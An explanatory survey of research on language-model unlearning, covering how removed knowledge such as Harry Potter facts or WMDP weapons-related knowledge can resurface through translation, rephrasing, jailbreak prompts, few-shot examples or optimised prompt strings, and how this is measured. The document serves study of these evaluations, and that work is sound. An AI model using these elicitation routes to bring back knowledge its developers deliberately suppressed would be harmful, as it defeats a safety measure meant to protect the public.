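# Whether unlearned knowledge resurfaces in other languages, fiction, code and other distant contexts, and how this is tested

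## What does it mean for a model to forget?

Unlearning is further training, or direct editing, that aims to make a language model behave as if it had never learned certain material. Demand for it comes from privacy law, which lets people ask for the deletion of their data, from copyright holders, and from developers who want to reduce their models' knowledge of pathogens. Training a new model without the unwanted text would solve the problem, but it is too expensive. Meta used more than 184,000 GPU hours to train Llama-2-7B, one of its smaller models. Researchers therefore look for methods that take only hours. It is hard to tell whether these methods have worked, because a model may stop answering its developers' questions but still use the same knowledge in another language, a story or a computer program.

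### The Harry Potter case

In October 2023, Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich reported in *Who's Harry Potter?* that about one GPU-hour of extra training had made Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. They estimated what a model that had never been trained on the books would write, using two methods. They trained a copy of the model on more Potter text and noted which words it then favoured more. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions with generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch, and recorded how the original model continued the substituted text. Then they trained the model on the real books, with the generic continuations as the correct answers.

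The unlearning seemed to work. Given the words "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the new model continued with "a talking cat and a dragon". On 300 prompts meant to draw out knowledge of the books, its Familiarity score, judged by GPT-4, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its general abilities barely changed, with its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, going from 0.577 to 0.557. A few details still leaked, as the model named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools and knew the wizards' insult "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich suspected that their tests might miss less conventional ways of getting at the knowledge, so they published the model and invited others to try.

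Other tests did find remaining knowledge of Harry Potter. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) gave the model ten queries and got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter, along with near misses such as a "harry harris series". One answer correctly said that the word "muggle" comes from the Harry Potter books but credited them to Terry Pratchett. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) shows that Russian questions about Harry, Dumbledore and Snape easily drew out Potter facts.

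Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) went beyond these anecdotes with systematic tests in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Six of their eight tests again used the Familiarity score, on which the unlearned model normally scored 77% below the original. The first used GPT-4 to translate the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Both models scored lower, and the unlearned one stayed below the original. The researchers took this as a sign that the forgetting had carried over, but warned that Llama-2 was too weak in those languages for the test to show much. This is in some tension with the Russian anecdotes, but both can be true, because a model can know who Dumbledore is and still fail to finish a Potter sentence with the right names. The second test used jailbreak prompts, which are worded to coax a model past its restrictions, and raised the unlearned model's score modestly. The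 third put a summary of the series or the opening lines of the first book before the prompt, which also raised the score. The fourth retrained the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the series, and brought it close to the original's starting score.

For the fifth and sixth tests, Lynch and colleagues replaced Familiarity with a set of 1,239 trivia questions. They suspected that Familiarity overstated how well the method worked, since a model scores well on it only by producing Potter-specific words, which the training had discouraged. The unlearned model did better than the original on short-answer questions, but most of the gap disappeared when the models only had to choose between two options. The sixth test used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal states. On easy questions, the probes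 recovered the right answer from the unlearned model as accurately as from the original, and on hard ones slightly less accurately.

The last two tests compared unlearning with a simpler alternative and checked it for side effects. Instructing the original Llama-2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter lowered its Familiarity, but not as far as unlearning had. The unlearned model also did worse than the original in four of five neighbouring subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Potter films, which is evidence of over-forgetting, the loss of knowledge that the model should have kept.

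The trivia result is the strongest evidence against the original claim, but Lynch and colleagues could compare the unlearned model only with the original Llama-2. They had no Llama-2 trained without any text about Harry Potter, so they could not say how many two-option questions such a model would get right by common sense or luck.

### How a model holds a fact

A language model stores what it knows in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a list of facts. Much of the research on where facts are stored points to the MLP layers, blocks of weights that alternate with the attention layers and process each position in the text separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simplified example in which one unit becomes active when the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, another represents "in San Francisco", and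 a large weight between the two encodes the fact that the bridge is there. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), there is strong evidence for this kind of storage, in which a key retrieves a value. But the location varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that the early MLP layers were most important in GPT-type models, while facts were more concentrated in the attention layers in the Qwen family.

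Eldan and Russinovich thought in similar terms. They wanted to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", and saw little use in deleting the name. Training may not break such a link, however. Suppose a question in English and a question in Hindi both depend on one stored association. Weakening that association would affect both answers. But training on English passages could instead leave the association intact and change only what the model writes after similar English passages, so the model might still be able to answer the question in Hindi.

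### The standard of comparison

The forget set is the collection of texts or facts that the model should lose, and the retain set is what it should keep. The standard for real forgetting is the reference model, which developers would get by training on everything except the forget set. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict definition. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different sets of weights, each with some probability. Unlearning is exact if the weights it produces follow the same probability distribution as weights from the same training procedure run without the forget set. Agreeing with the reference model on a finite list of prompts is not enough to meet this definition.

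A forget set chosen for convenience may also leave out some of the documents that taught the model the fact, as Xu and colleagues point out. And the request may be narrower than it looks. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) deals with requests to stop a model from reciting songs or books word for word while preserving its knowledge about them. If that was the request, the model's ability to summarise a book's plot in Russian is not an unlearning failure.

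### How the methods work

Ordinary training makes the next word of a text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget texts, and it has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that it keeps updating the model at full strength on examples the model has already forgotten, until the model writes gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

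NPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, treats each forget answer as a response that people have rejected. If p is the probability that the current model gives the answer and p₀ the probability before unlearning, the loss for one example is (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where β is a setting the experimenter chooses. The resulting push equals that of gradient ascent times 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β). That factor is 1 at the start, when p equals p₀, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the training slows down by itself. (Papers on NPO use "reference model" for the model before unlearning, which is nearly the opposite of the sense above.)

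SimNPO removes the comparison with p₀ and adjusts for the length of the answer. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Simplicity Prevails* because NPO can apply much of its unlearning to answers the model had barely memorised and too little to those it had memorised well.

Refusal training is the most transparent of these methods. The experimenter pairs each forget question with a reply such as "I do not know the answer" and trains the model to give that reply, usually while also training it on the retain set. This procedure does not act directly on the model's knowledge of the answer.

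RMU works on a model's internal states instead of its answers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes it as training the model so that forget text shifts the internal state at a chosen layer in one randomly chosen direction, while the states for retain text stay close to the original model's. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed that this lowers the model's confidence in its next word, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies.

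### Taught facts and pretrained facts

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is one of three benchmarks that recur in this research, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the field's de facto testbed. It uses 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. Experimenters first train a model on all 200, then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. They can easily make a reference model for comparison by training a fresh copy on only the other authors. Maini and colleagues found that none of their baseline methods was effective by that standard.

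WMDP uses four-option questions to test knowledge that models actually have about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) had 4,157 questions; the conference version has 3,668 and introduces the unlearning method RMU. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) has 13,131 test items about 200 famous people, including fill-in-the-blank items, direct questions and nine kinds of adversarial prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues used LLaMA3 8B to filter out questions that model could not already answer. They supply only each person's name, not a forget set, so experimenters have to produce the training texts themselves.

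TOFU's facts about invented authors enter the model late, in one language and one format, from a source the experimenter controls completely. If one of them fails to turn up in Spanish after unlearning, the model may never have been able to recall it in Spanish. Facts about famous people such as Stephen King, learned in pretraining, avoid that artificiality. But they may have come from any number of documents, and Jin and colleagues compare finding all those documents to looking for a needle in a haystack. Nobody has the reference model for these facts either, as in the Harry Potter case.

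### Suppression and erasure

Suppression stops a model from giving the answer on some routes (ways of reaching a fact) but leaves the information in its weights. Erasure removes the information from the weights, so no route leads to it.

Researchers disagree about whether current methods remove knowledge or only suppress it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a category between the two, in which the internal trace of the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable, and classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely the field uses the word "unlearning", similarly argues that much of what is called unlearning lowers the probability of certain outputs without matching a retrained model. *SoK* (2025), a survey, accepts openly acknowledged suppression as a pragmatic choice because true removal is hard to guarantee.

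*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), by contrast, counts both RMU and NPO as erasure. The disagreement is partly about what "erased" means. The paper considers knowledge erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back while the weights stay fixed, and it accepts that light retraining can restore some of what RMU and NPO removed. Under the stricter definition, knowledge that returns after training on something else was never erased. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that supposedly erased knowledge remained detectable in the weights and came back when the network was trained on unrelated data. Whether this holds for the larger models in practical use is still open.

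Passing an unlearning test doesn't show whether a model's knowledge was erased or only suppressed, because the test covers only some ways of drawing the knowledge out, and erasure means that none would work. For example, Li and colleagues reported that CUT, the forerunner of RMU, lowered accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. A model that had lost the knowledge would score like that, but so would one that still had it and answered badly whenever the text looked like a biosecurity question. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes the second possibility formally, as a case where the last stage of a model, which turns internal states into words, has become insensitive to information that the earlier layers still carry.

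Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model remembers than passing is that it has forgotten, provided the model could not have got the answer any other way. Shostack discarded one of his own results because it did not meet this condition. The model had defined "mudblood" as a slur about mixed ancestry, but his prompt had already called it a slur, and the word contains "blood", so a model with no memory of the Harry Potter books might have given the same answer.

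### Kinds of distance

A context is distant if it differs from the forget set in language, genre, task or number of reasoning steps. Rewording a question or altering its form is a smaller change. One harmless fact, that Harry Potter's best friends are Ron and Hermione, can illustrate all of these changes.

| Kind of distance | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The words of the question | Asking for Harry's "closest companions" |
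| Question form | The kind of answer required | Choosing between two names, or naming the boy whose friends are Ron and Hermione |
| Reasoning | The number of facts to combine | Asking for the surname of Harry's best male friend's sister |
| Language | The language of question or answer | Asking in Hindi, answering in English |
| Genre | The kind of text | A bedtime story about Harry in which his friends need names |
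| Task | What the model is doing | A program that stores each character with a list of friends |

These changes can combine, and they depend on the data used for unlearning. TOFU's forget set consists of questions and answers, so a direct question is close to it. The WMDP method tr
ained on scientific papers and code repositories, so the benchmark's ordinary multiple-choice test already involves a change of form.

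Ideally, a study would report one figure for each kind of distance, the residual access, which is the share of a fact's original accessibility, above the reference model's level, that remains after unlearning. No study measures all these kinds on one scale. Lynch and colleagues changed both the language and the form of question on a single model. Changing the form appeared to bring back far more, but they scored the language test by Familiarity and the form test by correct answers, so the two results can't be ranked. RWKU comes closer, with one score for rewordings, reversed questions, multiple choice and questions in French, German and Spanish, but it doesn't include stories or programs.

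## How is leftover knowledge measured?

To work out residual access on one route, researchers need three versions of a model: the model before unlearning, the unlearned model and the reference model. They put the same question to all three and record how likely each model finds the correct answer. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, use this score in a study of 174 combinations of language and script. They define it as

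R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

where p_U is the likelihood of the correct answer in the unlearned model, p_O the likelihood in the reference model (which they call the oracle), and p_FT the likelihood before unlearning. If R is 0, the unlearned model finds the answer exactly as likely as the reference model does. If R is 1, unlearning has made no difference. R can also be negative, which happens when unlearning pushes the answer below the level of a model that never learned it.

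Researchers can measure leftover knowledge without having the model write anything. They feed in the question followed by the correct answer, and record the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers would then nearly always score worse than short ones, so researchers take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36, and its score is the cube root of that, 0.71.

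Predicting the easy words in an answer raises this score, as does predicting the fact itself. For example, one answer in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model with no training data about Montenegro can predict most of that sentence from the question, so p_O is usually well above zero, and the formula subtracts it.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, experimenters make a model unlearn some facts using English questions and answers, so English is the trained route. They then test the model in English, Hindi and Swahili.

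| Route | Before (p_FT) | Reference (p_O) | After (p_U) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Hindi | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Swahili | 0.12 | 0.10 | – | Not scored |

In English, the model started 0.80 above the reference level and is now 0.04 above it, so R is 0.04/0.80, or 0.05. In Hindi, it started only 0.30 above and is still 0.18 above, so R is 0.60. The model has therefore kept more than half of the access it had in Hindi. The Hindi likelihood after unlearning, 0.28, might look reassuringly low on its own because the model was never very good at producing these answers in Hindi.

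In Swahili, the gap between the original model and the reference model is only 0.02. If the unlearned model scored 0.11, R would be 0.5, and if it scored 0.13, R would be 1.5. A change of 0.01 in the score, which could easily be noise, moves R by half its scale. Skow and colleagues therefore score a route only if p_FT is at least 0.10 and exceeds p_O by at least 0.05. This excludes the Swahili route, which has a high enough p_FT but too small a gap.

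In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 metrics, including the probability of the correct answer, track what a model knows. They trained 30 models on a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar data without those facts, then calculated how often a randomly chosen model with the knowledge would outscore one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answer probability scored 0.82 and word overlap with the correct answer scored 0.79, so both would rank roughly one pair in five the wrong way round. They did not test R, which should do better than raw probability because it compares each model with its own reference model on the same route.

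### TOFU's criterion

R measures how much access is left. TOFU's criterion is instead whether a statistical test can distinguish the unlearned model from the reference model. For each forget question, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style, such as one that gave Montenegro's genre as romance. The truth ratio is the average likelihood of the wrong answers divided by the likelihood of the paraphrased correct answer. A model that knows the fact should have a low ratio. In *Nullify* (2026), the ratios peaked at 0.56 to 0.58 before unlearning, but centred on about 0.90 in the reference model.

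The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' truth ratios across the whole forget set. For every possible value, it takes the share of questions with a ratio at or below that value in each model, and D is the largest difference between the two shares. With n ratios from one model and m from the other, the test finds a difference at significance level α if

D > √(−ln(α/2)/2) × √((n + m)/(nm))

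The p-value is the smallest significance level (α) at which the test still finds a difference. A high p-value means the models look alike, so it counts as a pass.

Researchers disagree on the pass mark. Maini and colleagues used 0.05, while Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, give TOFU's criterion as p above 0.1, which is harder to pass. They compared seven methods in English on three models, and only UNLEARN, which they had developed themselves, passed at 0.1. Another method, FLAT, had p-values of 0.084, 0.069 and 0.077, so it would have passed on all three models at 0.05.

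The test detects a model that has forgotten nothing. Maini and colleagues got p-values from 0.77 to 0.99 when they compared reference models with one another on forget questions, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared a reference model with one trained on everything. Dorna and colleagues found that the truth ratio was the best of their 12 metrics at separating models with and without the knowledge, scoring 0.95. Its score was much worse when they retrained unlearned models on the forget set, because many of those models recovered their old scores faster than a reference model learned the material. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that handle both images and text, where the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test separated the models best but was less robust than the truth ratio to retraining and to compression of the weights.

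### Why a pass doesn't prove that nothing is left

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it has too little data. By the formula above, with the pass mark at 0.1, a model passes on TOFU's smallest forget set (40 questions) if D is below about 0.27, but on the largest (400 questions) only if D is below about 0.09. A model with D at 0.2 would pass on the smallest set and fail on the largest. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also notes that the p-value measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is. Every method it tested did worse when the forget set grew from 40 questions to 200.

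The results in *Nullify* look like another case of this. Its method steers a model's internal states while the model is running. On 200 questions, the truth ratios centred on 0.86, against 0.90 in the reference model, and p was 0.96. On 400 questions, they centred on 0.87, against 0.91, and p was 0.58. The gap was 0.04 both times, so the larger sample may explain much of the fall in p. Both results pass comfortably, but the method does no training, so it presumably leaves the facts in the weights.

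A researcher who wants to show that two models are alike can use an equivalence test, which presumes they differ until the data show otherwise. Too little data therefore makes the models fail the test. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses such a test for image classifiers. It sets a margin of five percentage points in advance and accepts two methods as equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. For one noisy measure, the researchers calculated that they would need about 40 image classes to settle the question, but they had ten. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that work as agents, keeps the ordinary kind of test but states in advance what it could detect. Given an assumed correlation between pairs, 600 paired observations would detect a 30% relative fall in leakage more than 95%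 of the time. *CLEAR* (2024), which adds images to TOFU's idea of fictitious authors, replaces the p-value with a measure of distance between the two distributions, because the p-value sometimes didn't follow the differences in the data.

More data would not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of TOFU. The test's p-value, reported as a base-10 logarithm where 0 is a perfect score, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. That is still a clear fail, but it looks like a lot of progress. Yet the unlearned model still gave the original answers, word for word, to questions about a forgotten author's books and parents. The test uses paraphrased answers, and when Cho and colleagues used the original wording instead, the score dropped to −31.05.

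The researchers instead have each model write 100 answers to every question, rather than using fixed answers, and check the probability the other model assigns to them. By this measure, many methods with good TOFU scores left the model further from the reference than it was before unlearning.

Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025), in *REMIND*, found traces of unlearning by testing slightly altered texts. A model's loss on a text measures how improbable the text is according to the model, and the losses on forgotten texts overlapped with those on texts the model had never seen. But when they swapped some words for similar ones, the loss changed much less for forgotten texts than for unseen ones. This is evidence that the model still responds differently to forgotten text than to new text, and so falls short of the standard set by the reference model, but it doesn't show that anyone could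 recover the content.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Researchers can stop unlearning at any step, and this choice affects every later measurement. If they stop early, the model keeps its other knowledge but still reveals the targeted knowledge in many contexts, while if they continue too long, it may reveal nothing because it writes gibberish. So comparing two methods on Hindi questions means little if one method's model has forgotten more in English than the other's.

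Skow and colleagues deal with this by saving the model often and using the first version that has forgotten enough on the trained routes. They define progress as the share of the original gap that has closed, or 1 − R. Average progress across the languages used for unlearning must reach 0.95, with no single language below 0.90. The English route in the worked example, with R at 0.05, just qualifies. When they unlearned in one language at a time, SimNPO removed 97.2% of the access on the trained route, GradDiff 99.7% and RMU 100.2%. Because these figures are close, a large difference between the methods in other languages is unlikely to come from one method having done more unlearning.

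Dorna and colleagues show what can happen without matching. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning attempts and compared the results on a scale where a higher score means less knowledge. The reference model scored 0.31 and SimNPO 0.32, but GradDiff scored 0.97. GradDiff would easily have ranked first on forgetting alone, but it came last in their overall ranking, which also counts how closely a model's behaviour resembles the reference model's. They warn that combining the scores differently can produce a very different ranking.

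### Averages and single leaks

A model that has completely lost 95 of 100 facts and kept five in full has an average R of 0.05. So does a model that keeps a faint trace of every fact, with an R of 0.05 for each. A rule that fails a model for any correct answer would fail the first model and might well pass the second. This stricter rule makes more sense for privacy, because one leaked address is a breach no matter how many others the model has forgotten.

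An average over routes can hide even more, because R can be negative on some routes and offset positive values on others. When Skow and colleagues tested GradDiff in languages other than the trained one, it had removed an average of 110.5% of the original access, taking it past the reference level. But 26.2% of the access remained in the worst language. They therefore report the maximum R as well as the mean.

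The measured leak rate also depends on what counts as a leak. In one of their experiments, Skow and colleagues split each correct answer into separate facts and had an AI judge mark each fact as undisclosed, partly disclosed or fully disclosed. For one group of unlearned Aya models, 29% of answers fully disclosed every fact, and 52% disclosed at least part of one.

Any-leak rules, which fail a model for a single correct answer, are more likely to fail it by luck as the number of questions grows. Suppose a reference model guesses the right answer to 5% of questions about an author absent from its training data. If there are 20 questions and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the rule would usually fail a model that had nothing to forget. Researchers can interpret an any-leak result only if they apply the same rule to the reference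 model.

### What can imitate resurfacing or forgetting

A model may fail a test in another language or context because it could never use the knowledge there, and this can be mistaken for forgetting. Skow and colleagues taught models facts in one language and checked whether the models could use them when both question and answer were in another. Llama could use the facts well enough to be worth testing in only 29.6% of the other languages, and Aya in 65.3%. Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing each language or context before unlearning and dropping those where the model couldn't use the knowledge. A bad translation can also make a model seem to have forgotten, since it may fail because the question no longer makes sense. For Lizzo and Heck's translations, bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each language or script and accepted between 93% and 99% of them.

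Broken output can also look like forgetting. Maini and colleagues admit that a model that writes gibberish can pass their test, because it may find right and wrong answers equally unlikely, so they report general ability alongside the p-value. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, one rival method passed with a p-value of 0.58, but the model had collapsed. In their robustness tests, Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general ability. Skow and colleagues count gibberish and answers in the wrong language separately from leaks. In an attempt to improve unlearning in Llama by giving some languages more weight, full leakage fell from 31.8% to 26.3%, but gibberish rose from 5.7% to 18.5%, so at least some of the apparent gain may have come from damage to the model.

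Lucky guesses make it look as if knowledge has resurfaced. Guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right, which is easy to allow for, but the baseline for word overlap is less obvious. Llama-2-7B's answers to questions about TOFU's authors scored 0.36 for overlap with the correct answers before training on TOFU and 0.98 afterwards. Models can also score higher by learning a benchmark's patterns. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's authors. It then did better on TOFU questions it had never seen. A reference model trained on the same retain set would learn the same patterns, so it is a better baseline than chance.

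The prompt can also supply the answer. Some studies test unlearned models by using a computer to find a string of text that makes correct answers more likely when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues calculated that a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits of information. Storing enough answers to get 55% on WMDP's biology questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain them. To check whether this happens, they used a model that had not gone through unlearning and so had nothing to recover. They trained a copy of it on the test questions and optimised a string on that copy. The string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They recommend that researchers limit how much information a test may add and report the amount.

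How researchers read the model's answer can matter just as much. Feng and colleagues tested an unlearned model with an optimised string in front of the questions. It scored 53.9% when they took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, and 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. They concluded that the higher score may overstate how much knowledge is left in the model.

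There are usually too many written answers for people to mark. Skow and colleagues used an AI model, Qwen3.5-27B, as the judge and compared its verdicts on 192 facts with those of a person who had not seen the model's. They made the check harder by taking half of the answers from cases where two AI judges had disagreed. The judge and the person agreed 94.7% of the time on whether an answer had leaked in full, and 88.6% of the time on whether it had disclosed anything at all. Most of the judge's errors on partial leaks were missed disclosures, and it found some disclosure 11.4 percentage points less often than the person did. The 52% for the Aya models may therefore be too low, although the answers in this check came from a smaller Llama model.

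## Does forgetting hold when the question changes form?

The smallest change from the forget set is to ask about the same fact in the same language but in a different form. A model that has forgotten the year Stephen King was born should do equally badly whether a question asks for the year, leaves a blank for it or lists it among four options. Lynch and colleagues found that the Harry Potter model's performance did vary with the form of the question, but they tested only one unlearned model. Later studies cover more models, methods and kinds of question, and in most of them the forgetting is weaker when the question doesn't look like the training examples.

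### Early tests on hazardous knowledge

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent with training to keep the model's ordinary output unchanged. They applied both to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material and a collection of Wikipedia biology articles. Unlearning lowered multiple-choice accuracy to below 20% in every case. They then rewrote the questions as poems or conversations, swapped technical terms for everyday words, added filler text, translated the questions into 11 languages, or put five answered questions from an unrelated subject before them.

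These changes raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. The largest increase came from translating cybersecurity questions into Farsi, which raised accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score below chance because it often gives no valid answer, so Doshi and Stickland also reported accuracy on only the questions the model answered. On those, the unlearned model scored 51% in English and 47% in Farsi, and the original model scored 47% in English. These figures imply that the unlearned model answered about 2% of the questions in English and 38% in Farsi. So translation mainly made it answer more often, and its answers were about as accurate as the original's. This suggests that some knowledge remained, although the model may have been answering the easier questions.

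Doshi and Stickland raised the biology accuracy of Llama with RMU from 13.6% to 37.6% by adding five answered questions about jurisprudence to the prompt. The original model scored 69.6%. Examples like these worked best in five of the 12 combinations of model, method and subject, and translation worked best in another five. Poems and conversations never worked best, and in one combination nothing helped. Doshi and Stickland tried more than 40 variations on each model and tabulated only the most effective, which favours results that were high by chance.

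Even with the best variations, the models scored well below their original accuracy. Further training on ordinary web text restored most of the lost accuracy, and after 1,000 steps Llama with RMU scored 69.5% on biology. Doshi and Stickland concluded that the methods had probably taught the models to filter out answers and had not removed the information.

### One fact in four formats

Accuracy can be low because a model lacks a fact or because it refuses to answer, so Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. Their benchmark, ORT, covers 200 famous people and uses four formats: plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, and questions answered one character at a time. The multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the character-by-character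 questions cover the same facts as the plain ones, so a difference within either pair comes from the format.

They tested refusal training, gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a refusal to its original answer. They also tested their own method, concept redirection. The table gives the percentage by which each method lowered the probability of the correct answer in Llama3-8B.

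| Method | Plain question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 |
| DPO | 48.9 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| NPO | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 17.3 |
| Concept redirection | 71.5 | 59.6 | 24.5 | 28.7 |

Refusal training and DPO work best on plain questions and worst on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consists of question-answer pairs and resembles multiple choice the least. They call this cross-task transfer failure. The models' results on general tests fit this explanation. Both methods did little harm on two multiple-choice benchmarks but clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to write out its answer.

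Gradient ascent and NPO train on running text and do about equally well on plain questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. They do worse when the answer consists of tokens they never suppressed, which Ye and colleagues call unseen token generalization failure. If training makes the token "1947" improbable in text about Stephen King, the model will do worse on a plain question about his year of birth and on a sentence with a blank for it, because both require it to write "1947". But if 1947 is option A in a multiple-choice question, the model only has to write "A", which training did not make less likely. Spelling out an answer also avoids the suppressed token, because a word and its separate letters are different tokens.

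The percentages in the table exaggerate the difference between formats, because even a model that knew nothing about Stephen King would give the right letter some probability. With four options, that floor would be about 25%. Llama3 started at 71.5% on multiple choice, so complete forgetting would lower the figure by 65%, not 100%. Measured against the floor, gradient ascent removed about 31% of the model's access and refusal training about 9%. This makes the gap between multiple choice and the other formats smaller, but a gap remains. Ye and colleagues had no reference model, so the floors for the other three formats are unknown.

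A bigger problem for refusal training is that it also suppressed facts the models were meant to keep (the retain set). It lowered the probability of correct answers about those facts by 48% on plain questions, 29% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 5% on multiple choice. Most of its apparent success on plain questions was therefore a general reluctance to answer them, and on multiple choice it affected the forget set hardly more than the retain set. This left little targeted forgetting to transfer between question forms. Gradient ascent was more selective. It lowered the probability by 42% for the forget set and 8% for the retain set on plain questions, and by 20% and 8% on multiple choice, so its targeted forgetting did weaken when the answer was a letter.

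Mistral-7B gave similar results on multiple choice, where gradient ascent and NPO lowered the probability by only 3.0% and 3.5%. On spelled-out answers, NPO lowered the probability by 80%, but it also lowered it by 72% on the retain set, so it had mostly damaged the model's ability to spell out answers about anyone.

Concept redirection is meant to make forgetting hold across different forms of a question by changing how the model recognises a person. Ye and colleagues record the activity that the name "Stephen King" produces in one MLP layer, then adjust the layer's weights so that the name instead produces the activity for another person, such as Donald Trump. A constraint estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries keeps the layer's responses to other text almost unchanged. The edit takes 21 seconds. When the researchers asked the edited model for King's first published novel, it named *The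 Art of the Deal*.

This method did better than the others in every format on Llama3, and it lowered the probability of retained facts by at most 7.8%. But forgetting still depended on the form of the question. The reduction for targeted facts was 71.5% on plain questions and 24.5% on multiple choice (about 38% after allowing for guesses). The edit also depends on the model processing the name, and none of ORT's four formats specifically tests questions that leave the name out.

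### Two sets of questions about the same claims

Forgetting may also fail to carry over between broadly similar questions. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this with claims from scientific papers. They wrote up to eight questions about each claim, in formats including multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank, and divided them into two sets. They then made the model unlearn one set and tested it on both. Their main model was OLMo-3-7B, which they chose because its developers' training corpus, Dolma, contains the papers.

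On computer science claims, running GradDiff on set 1 lowered accuracy on that set from 94% to 58%, but lowered accuracy on set 2 only from 89% to 88%. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress answers to particular questions more than knowledge of the claims behind them.

The full results are more mixed. Unlearning set 2 with GradDiff instead lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points on that set and 16 on set 1. On claims from retracted papers, unlearning set 2 lowered accuracy by 41 points on that set and 33 on set 1. Some of these losses are probably general damage, since accuracy also fell, by 6 and 19 points, on claims from other papers that the model should have kept. In another case, NPO with retain training lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on medical claims from 72% to 27% on the set it had unlearned and from 56% to 15% on the other. But its score on MMLU, a broad test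 of knowledge, also fell from 65% to 47%. Forgetting sometimes carries over to other questions about a claim, but the model often also loses knowledge that nobody wanted to remove.

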